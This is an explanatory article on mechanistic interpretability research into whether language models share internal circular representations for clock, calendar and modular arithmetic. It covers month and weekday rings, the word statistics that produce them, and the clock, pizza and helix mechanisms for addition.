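# Whether Neural Networks Reuse One Internal Representation for Clock and Calendar Arithmetic

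## What would it mean for two tasks to share one representation?

Clock and calendar questions have become a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute internally. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, can answer "What time is it four hours after 22:00?" and "What month is six months after August?". The questions use different units and words, but the arithmetic has the same structure, and researchers have asked whether the model uses the same internal parts for both.

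Number the hours from 0 to 23 and the months from 1 (January) to 12 (December). Four hours after 22:00 is 22 + 4 = 26. No clock shows 26, so take away a full day of 24 hours, which leaves 02:00. Six months after August is 8 + 6 = 14, and taking away a full year leaves 2, or February. In the usual notation:

(22 + 4) mod 24 = 2

(8 + 6) mod 12 = 2

The expression "a mod m" means the remainder after dividing a by m, and modular arithmetic is arithmetic on such remainders. For months, a remainder of 0 stands for December, since 12 mod 12 is 0. Questions that can be answered this way, such as which month comes six months after August, are cyclic tasks. In that example, August (month 8) is the input concept, six is the offset, 14 is the pre-wrap sum, and the step from 14 back to 2 is the wrap-around.

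One way to find the month six months after August is to count from 8 up to 14, then subtract 12 to get 2, or February. Another is to stay on the cycle throughout. If the months are placed 30° apart on a clock face with December at the top, August is at 240° and six months is a turn of 180°. The sum is 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is February. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so we can't tell which one a model uses from its correct answers and have to look at its errors or its internal workings.

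### The parts of a transformer

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which occupies one position. At every position, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, which its 32 layers update one after another. This list is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

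Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one word position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then works on each position separately. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces a single number in response to some pattern in the stream, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the stream. In the month question, "six" and "August" are at different positions, and the model has to produce the answer at the last one. Neurons at the last position can combine the month and the offset only after attention heads have brought both there.

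The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation, which can be treated as a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Several thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but it still has distances, angles and planes. A subspace is a small set of directions within that space. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can pass along several pieces of information through the same stream by keeping them in different subspaces. A plane is a subspace with two dimensions, which is enough room for a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues projected weekday activations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, another open model, onto a plane and got a clear ring.

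### Four things that sharing can mean

If months form a ring and hours also form a ring, the two tasks share a *shape*, but the rings need not lie in the same plane. The months could occupy one plane and the hours another at right angles to it, in which case a change to the month plane would leave the hour plane unchanged.

Sharing *directions* is a stronger condition. It requires both tasks to use the same subspace, with a result of 2 at the same place in it whether it stands for February or 02:00. Any later layer that reads this subspace will respond to both in the same way. But the two tasks could still rely on different parts of the network. Every part of a transformer writes by adding to the residual stream, so one group of neurons could write the month results to this subspace and another group the hour results.

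Sharing *components* means that the same heads or neurons do work for both tasks. How much this shows depends on the size of the components. Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the circuit, the set of components that together carry out a task, for six tasks in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. When they counted whole MLP blocks and attention heads as components, switching off another task's circuit did about as much damage as switching off the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one of their two search methods. With single neurons as components, the same method gave a difference of 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, which ranged from addition to school science questions, and 14 of the 17 were entire MLP blocks. These large blocks more plausibly do general work that every task needs than run a single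 algorithm for both addition and school science.

Two tasks can also use the same components but different directions. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, examined transformers that had to track several independent processes at once. The models kept the processes in subspaces at right angles to one another, but a single attention head could serve more than one process.

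The last sense is sharing a *computation*, meaning that both tasks go through the same intermediate quantities in the same order, for instance a number for the input concept, then a sum before wrapping, then a remainder. Circuits that look different can share a computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small models for one copying task (after A B C D … A B C, produce D), using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The connections they found varied with the rarity of the words, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Much of the visible difference was therefore a by-product of the search. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial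 Unintelligence?*, make a similar distinction for cyclic tasks, arguing that which units two tasks reuse is a separate question from whether an activation from one task has the right effect inside the other.

Shape and computation are the pair most often confused, but either can change without the other. In a two-layer linear network without biases, an input *x* produces the hidden activation *W*₁*x* and the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. If we replace *W*₁ with *GW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*G*⁻¹, where *G* is any invertible matrix, the output stays the same for every input because *G*⁻¹ undoes *G*, but a ring in the hidden activations may become a long, thin ellipse. If we instead keep *W*₁ and change only *W*₂, the ring stays the same but the network computes a different function.

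Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out this separation between function and geometry in full for two-layer linear networks and also found it in simulations of nonlinear ones. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also shows that nonlinear networks can compute the same function with different geometry. But Braun and colleagues found that networks whose behaviour is robust to small random changes in their weights have much less freedom, and have to use representations that fit the task. If ordinary training tends to produce such robust networks, a representation's shape carries some information about its function.

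### Three hypotheses

Under the *separate machinery* hypothesis, the model has separate parts for each cycle. With offsets of up to one full cycle, there are 144 month questions, 49 weekday questions and 576 hour questions, and a model with eight billion parameters has ample room to memorise all 769 answers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an interpretability company's account of its own research, argues that we should expect reuse because a model has a finite number of parameters for everything it must learn, so training favours parts that serve several related tasks. That seems right for a model's abilities taken together, but the pressure may be slight for tasks this small.

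Under the *adjustable cycle* hypothesis, one mechanism turns around a circle, and the question sets its period to 7, 12 or 24. The period matters from the start because four steps are a turn of 60° for hours, 120° for months and about 206° for weekdays. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) call a modular algorithm like this the natural guess, given that language models represent these concepts on circles and small transformers trained only on modular addition compute with periodic functions.

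Under the *add-then-convert* hypothesis, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 just as it would for a plain sum, and then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B works this way. They describe the procedure as a small causal model in which one variable holds the base: 7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 24 for hours, and infinity for plain sums, which never wrap around. The base is used only in the final step. Even under this hypothesis, the tasks would share only the addition, because turning August into 8 takes different knowledge from turning 22:00 into 22, and turning 14 into February takes different knowledge from turning 26 into 02:00.

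Two experiments help distinguish the hypotheses. One compares "two months after December" with "two months after March". The other uses activation patching, which copies all or part of an activation from one run of the model into another. Here the experimenter copies the result of "6 + 8 =" into a run on an unrelated month question.

| Hypothesis | "Two months after December" | The result of 6 + 8, copied into a month question |
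|---|---|---|
| Separate machinery | No firm prediction; errors need not resemble those for hours or weekdays | No orderly effect, since the month parts do not use plain sums |
| Adjustable cycle | As easy as "two months after March": a 60° turn in both cases, with no 14 at any stage | No reliable February, since 14 is not a position on a 12-step circle |
| Add-then-convert | Harder than "two months after March": 14 has to wrap around, while 3 + 2 = 5 is May already | February |

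The reasoning behind the first comparison comes from Feucht and colleagues. A circle has no beginning, so a model that rotates should pass from December to January as easily as from March to April. The offset needs to stay fixed at two because questions that wrap around also tend to have larger offsets, which might be harder for any mechanism. Even a clear weakness on questions that wrap around would be only moderate evidence for addition, because a memorised table of months could show the same weakness if the training text seldom counted across the new year.

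Patching is the more informative experiment, because if months had separate machinery, there would be no reason to expect copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question to produce February. An adjustable cycle could also explain that result if plain sums run through the same mechanism with a very long period, say 100. A sum of 25 would separate the two explanations. It would lie a quarter of the way round the 100-step cycle, which the month parts would convert to March, whereas adding first and then converting gives January, since 25 − 24 = 1. Patching in the opposite direction also separates them. If the model adds first, copying the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum should make it answer 14, a number that a mechanism confined to the 12-step circle would never have represented.

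### Why the answer matters

When two tasks share a representation, training on one can improve the other. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on addition failed on longer numbers. When models also trained on related tasks, such as subtraction, with numbers of up to 32 digits, their addition often extended to roughly that length. Training them to copy the first of the two numbers gave no such benefit. Transfer correlated with reuse of the same attention heads, though this doesn't show that the reuse caused it, and the amount of transfer varied a good deal between training runs. By analogy, a model that uses its general adder for months might improve at month arithmetic by training on ordinary sums, while a model with a separate lookup table for months would not.

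The same coupling can also hurt performance. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared 24 pairs of tasks and found that further training on one task degraded the other more when the two shared more components. Freezing the shared components during that training recovered part of the lost performance, which suggests that the overlap was a cause of the degradation.

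Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) also ran such an experiment on calendar facts in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They edited the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct so that it would give false answers about the order of the months, for example that August comes eight months after January. The ring of months lost its shape and the model's score on a general reasoning test fell, and both effects were larger when the false answers were further from the true ones. This is weaker evidence about sharing than it looks, because the procedure made 36 edits in a row, which could have damaged anything that relied on the same weights, even if it was unrelated to months.

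A model can arrange the months in a clean ring without answering month questions by moving around it, as would be the case under add-then-convert. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the months in a circle even in simple word-embedding models. These models give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and have no way to do month arithmetic such as adding six to August.

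## Why do weekdays and months form circles inside language models?

In 2024, many interpretability researchers assumed that a language model stores each concept, such as "this text is French", along a single direction, so that an activation is a sum of a few of these directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues asked whether some concepts need more than one dimension. They searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for such concepts, and the clearest examples they found were calendar words arranged in circles.

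### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises the use of many directions at once. A single direction can represent a concept that lies along a line, but not one that forms a circle. Two directions would span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active at almost every point, which the penalty discourages. The autoencoder instead tends to learn many directions that point to different places around the circle. This happened when Engels and colleagues trained one with ten directions on artificial points from a circle.

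Entries for the same circle therefore point in similar directions, so grouping entries by the angles between them can reveal the circle. Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 entries from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and examined roughly half of them. For layer 8 of Mistral, they sorted 65,536 entries into about 2,700 clusters and examined about 2,000. They rebuilt the activations from each cluster's entries alone and plotted them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Weekdays and months lay in calendar order around a ring in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

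To distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from two unrelated one-dimensional features plotted together, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like labels for different breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates depend on each other however you rotate the axes, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions. It also fails the second condition because no straight line contains most of its points.

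Real data never meet such definitions exactly, so two scores measure how closely each cluster fits them. The first is the smallest amount of information that either coordinate gives about the other across 1,000 rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. On a ranking that combined the two scores, the GPT-2 clusters for weekdays, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000, though some clusters that nobody could interpret ranked higher. The scores are also purely statistical and don't depend on what the model does with the feature.

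A more recent objection comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which reports that one can recover the ring of the 366 calendar dates from how strongly twelve ordinary single-direction month features respond to each date. The ring's existence is not in dispute, but whether it is one two-dimensional feature or twelve overlapping one-dimensional ones may therefore be partly a matter of description.

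### Moving a point on the circle

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every offset up to a full cycle. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the others.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
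| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear rings for both weekdays and months but does no better than chance at calendar arithmetic, so a ring alone is not enough for the task. Of Mistral's 19 wrong month answers, 17 were exactly one month early, as if it had counted the starting month as the first step. Neither Mistral nor Llama could do the same sums in bare notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

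The researchers changed the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They reduced these activations to their five main PCA directions and fitted a linear map from those five numbers to a point on a circle, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at about 51° and so on. To turn Monday into Thursday, they replaced Monday's point in the circle's plane with Thursday's and set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts. If the model then completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday", the two coordinates in that plane are enough to determine which starting day the later layers use.

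They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months at each layer, and compared it with three alternatives: copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other starting day, copying only its five main PCA directions, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, and usually better than copying the five directions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last word position, so changes made at the original word in later layers come too late to affect the answer.

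Engels and colleagues repeated the Mistral weekday test with the plane from the sparse autoencoder, because the fitting procedure might have created a useful plane rather than found one. The autoencoder had learned from general text. They compared the answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word. At layer 8, the new answer scored on average 2.58 logits higher than the original with the fitted plane, and 2.01 higher with the autoencoder's. A difference of 2 logits makes one word about seven times as probable as the other. When they used the same layer 8 planes at layer 6, the fitted plane stopped working (the two answers scored level), but the autoencoder's still gave the new answer a lead of 2.32 logits. The autoencoder's results are good evidence that the plane was already in the model.

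They also moved the point to a grid of positions inside and outside the ring in Mistral's layer 5. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as one would expect if the angle encodes the day. This doesn't show that every angle is meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday ring is closer to seven separate states.

This work established that Mistral and Llama 3 read the starting day or month from a circle, but not that they add by turning around it. The intervention would also succeed if later layers used the circle's plane only to identify which of the seven days is present, then looked up its number or even the final answer. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use the circle at the step where it computes the sum. If so, the model must have the circle for some other reason.

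### From word counts to a circle

Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to a regularity in ordinary text. January appears near February about as often as June appears near July, and more often than January appears near August. To a good approximation, how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the gap between them.

They measured this in English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion words, by counting how often two words appear within 16 words of each other. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the frequency of the pair and *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) is the frequency one would expect from unrelated words, their association score is

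*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)]

The score is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding models learn only from counts of how often words appear together. Training gives each word a vector, and the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) approximately equals their score. The shape of the month vectors therefore follows from the 12-by-12 table of month scores.

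*C*(*d*) is the score of two months that are *d* steps apart. The direction of the gap makes no difference, so *C*(*d*) = *C*(−*d*). Because the score depends only on *d*, each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the right.

The next step is to find the table's eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that the table only rescales when one multiplies it by them. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Try a wave that completes *k* swings in a year, with the value cos(2π*kj*/12) at month *j*. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, at month *i*,

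Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*k*(*i* + *d*)/12)

where *d* runs over all twelve steps around the year. Because cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, this equals

cos(2π*ki*/12) × Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12) − sin(2π*ki*/12) × Σ *C*(*d*) sin(2π*kd*/12)

The last sum is zero: steps of *d* and −*d* have the same score but opposite sines, so they cancel. What remains is the wave we started with, multiplied by

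*λ*(*k*) = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12)

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue *λ*(*k*). The same steps with a sine wave give the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs of equal importance. (The exceptions are *k* = 0, which is constant, and *k* = 6, which alternates between +1 and −1 and has no sine partner.)

An embedding model with limited dimensions keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its entry in the unit-length eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. The constant wave shifts all months by the same amount, so centring the plot removes it. If the score falls smoothly as the gap between months grows, the largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to *k* = 1, because a slow wave has similar values at neighbouring months, the pairs with the highest scores. Month *i* then has the coordinates cos(2π*i*/12)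 and sin(2π*i*/12), times a common radius. These coordinates place the twelve months on a circle in calendar order, 30° apart.

A cycle of four seasons, with invented scores, is small enough to check by hand.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

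The cosine wave with one cycle per year is (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and by the spring row 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The summer and autumn rows give −0.8 and 0. The result is 0.8 times the original wave, so the wave's eigenvalue is 0.8. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. Dividing each wave by √2 gives it length one, and multiplying it by √0.8 then puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie in order on a circle of radius 0.63.

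The remaining wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a smaller eigenvalue, 0.4. It adds a third coordinate of +0.32 for winter and summer and −0.32 for spring and autumn, which bends the flat ring into a saddle. The ring of months also bends, because its next pair of waves completes two cycles a year. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the Mistral weekday and month features in three dimensions and found that both rings bend out of the plane in which Engels and colleagues had drawn them.

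Real months fit the derivation well but not perfectly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their scores. The first two eigenvalues, which would be equal under exact symmetry, were 2.17 and 1.59, and the typical step around the ring was 31° instead of 30°. Only about 16% of the occurrences of "may" passed a filter for the month, because the word is usually a verb.

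The theorem covers word embeddings, not transformers. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but this match doesn't prove that the theorem extends to transformers. A transformer can also adjust a word's representation to its context, which a fixed word vector can't do. When Gemma gets the word "May" alone, the word's activation stays off the ring in every layer, but when "May" follows "The month of the year is", its activation moves onto the ring over successive layers.

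### Months that never meet

The ring does not appear to come only from counts of months near other months. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in practice they edited the table of scores. They set every month–month score to 0, as though the months were unrelated, and left the other scores for their 25,000-word vocabulary unchanged. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors were close to the deleted scores.

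The information survived in other words. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" the other way round. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the time of year *t*. Each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time *t*(*i*), and its frequency rises and falls around it:

*P*(*i* given *t*) = *P*(*i*) × [1 + *g*(*t* − *t*(*i*))]

Here *g* is a bump that peaks at 0. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives a pair frequency that depends only on the gap between the times of year when each word is most common. This meets the derivation's condition for every seasonal word, not just the twelve month names. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block has only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the deletion hardly changes the leading waves.

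In a separate test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because they have no season. This result is relevant to add-then-convert, the hypothesis that a model turns August into 8 before adding. The ring comes from statistics that place August near July and "beach". It doesn't depend on any link between August and the number 8, so the model has to learn that link from something else.

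### Circles from compression and circles from computation

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying compression in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text, then trained a network to compress that list into fewer numbers and rebuild it. Words have to share directions when there are more words than dimensions, and earlier work had treated the resulting overlap mostly as noise. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap helps when words tend to appear together. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" helps the network guess correctly that "Christmas" is present too. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring in the network's weights, matching the ring in the raw word counts. The researchers replicated their main results on a second collection of web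 text.

The circle depends on the network having few dimensions relative to the number of features. In an artificial setup with twelve cyclically correlated features, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions used pairs of opposite directions, and those with twelve gave each feature its own direction.

Other circles can't come from word counts. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, showing it each pair of numbers only once so that no two numbers appeared together more often than chance. It still formed circles, because it needed sines and cosines to compute its answers. When they kept the directions that held these values and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell only from 100% to 94%, even though the replaced directions made up more than 90% of the dimensions. When they instead removed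 the directions that held the sines and cosines, accuracy fell to 3%.

One suggested test is whether the items in a ring occur together in the training data. Months do, so co-occurrence statistics are enough to explain their ring. But the test can't rule out that a model learns the circle from its training text and then comes to use it.

### The same circle from unrelated text

Storan and colleagues extended the theory in October 2026 from cycles to any group of symmetries, which is a set of rearrangements that leave the word scores unchanged. For months, the rearrangements are shifts around the year. For the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, they are shifts of every chord up or down by the same interval and a mirror operation that swaps major and minor. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in how often the chords occurred near one another. For these chords, the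 theory predicts two interleaved rings of twelve chords each. The predicted and computed positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

Neighbours on the chord ring are a fifth (seven semitones) apart, rather than one semitone. This order comes from which chords Bach used near each other. A ring's order, like its shape, can therefore come from how its items are used, and need not match counting order.

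Weekdays and months each have a cyclic pattern in text, so each can form a circle even if no part of the network processes both. The twelve major chords also form a twelve-point ring, for the same mathematical reason as the twelve months, but this does not suggest that a model uses its knowledge of music to add months.

The theory also predicts that the month and weekday rings, though alike in shape, lie in perpendicular planes if every month is equally associated with every weekday. That assumption seems roughly right, since August has no special tie to Tuesdays. It makes the dot product of any month's vector with any weekday's vector the same number, so the difference between two months is at right angles to the difference between two weekdays. If an experiment on a language model found months and weekdays in the same directions, word counts would not explain it, and their shared use in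 later layers would become a more likely explanation.

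## How can a network add numbers by using circles?

The ring of months can come from word counts alone, but some networks form circles because they calculate with them. The best understood is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained on addition modulo 113. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Training covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those first, and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from its weights how it calculated the answers.

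### Adding angles

Their name for the method was Fourier multiplication, but most later papers call it the clock algorithm. The network turns each number *a* into an angle *wa* and holds the cosine and sine of that angle, which fix a point on a circle. For a cycle of 12, *w* is 30°, as on a clock face. Adding the coordinates of two such points doesn't add their angles. For that, the network has to multiply:

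cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Take 8 + 6 modulo 12 again, with 8 at 240° (cosine −0.5, sine −0.87) and 6 at 180° (cosine −1, sine 0). The two formulas give

cosine: (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sine: (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. In the example, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. On a cycle of 113, the neighbours would score 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose the wrong answer.

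The network avoids this by using five circles with different step sizes. Moving from one number to the next covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the circle. The scores from the five circles all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. If the circles had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 in total and its neighbours about −2 each.

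Nanda and colleagues found that the weights leading from the MLP neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles. The sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' combined activity along the matching directions. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These ablations are the best evidence because they rule out the possibility that the waves are a by-product of some other method.

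### Clock or pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and argued that some use a different algorithm. An attention head can multiply because it scales information from one position by a weight that depends on the content of the positions. In some networks, they fixed these weights at a constant value, and those networks seemed to use the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle.

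In the clock example, the midpoint between 8 (240°) and 6 (180°) lies in the direction of 210°. The midpoint for 1 + 1, which also equals 2, lies at 30°, on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also the centre, although their sum is different. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so a pizza network should be less confident about numbers far apart on the circle, and Zhong and colleagues found this pattern. Using several circles compensates for this weakness because numbers opposite on one circle need not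 be opposite on another. With only one circle left, a pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

More recent work argues that the two algorithms are one. The reason is easiest to see in a single neuron. Suppose its input is a plain sum of two waves, cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *φ*), where *φ* is a fixed shift. This equals 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*). Real neurons have a bent response curve, and squaring is a convenient stand-in for it. The square is

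2 cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [1 + cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2*φ*)]

The first factor weakens the response for numbers that are far apart, as in the pizza, and the second contains the sum of the angles, as in the clock. So a neuron that only adds its inputs can still produce the clock's result, because its response curve multiplies. The shift has doubled, from *φ* to 2*φ*. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports this doubling between the input and output weights of trained two-layer networks. If the neurons' shifts are spread evenly, adding their outputs cancels *φ* and leaves a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the clock's score for candidate *c*.

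Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. For each circle, they plotted the inputs to its first-layer neurons. Both networks gave a filled disc rather than the ring a pure clock would give, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention again gave closely matching results. In deeper networks, later layers turned the disc into a ring.

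One design, a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side, instead formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flat projection of that torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two as the same family of shapes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that different networks also share an algorithm. In this account, each circle narrows down the answer, and the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the cycle's length.

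The unified account seems right for these architectures, though training doesn't guarantee that a neuron will settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives cases in which a single neuron trained on modular addition never does.

### Several circles for one number

Ordinary addition has no cycle, yet pretrained language models use circles for it too. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of them right. They measured how much each layer raised the score of every possible answer. For 15 + 93 = 108, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, another raised those of numbers ending in 8, and most MLPs gave more weight to numbers near 108. These scores rose and fell in waves across the possible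 answers, and the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

The researchers then filtered out either the long or the short waves and measured the accuracy that remained.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was right. Without short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

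On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* is at position *n* mod *T*. The number 14 is therefore at position 0 on the period-2 circle, position 4 on the period-5 circle and position 4 on the period-10 circle. So are 4 and 24, and every other number that ends in 4. Longer periods are needed to tell them apart:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
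| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 114 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The period-20 circle separates 14 from 4 and 24, and the period-50 circle separates 4 from 24. None of the six circles separates 14 from 114, so telling them apart requires a longer period or some other record of size.

The period-100 circle alone would be enough to identify any number from 0 to 99 if a model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle and 180° on the period-2 circle. The long periods give a number's rough size, and the short ones determine its last digit. Feucht and colleagues recovered all six periods from Llama-3.1-8B's activations on plain sums, and report that the model also uses such features to answer questions about months and hours.

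### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined circles with a straight line. A point that circles a line while moving steadily along it traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Their generalised helix has one line and four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so nine coordinates describe each number. They fitted it to three open models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% of these sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

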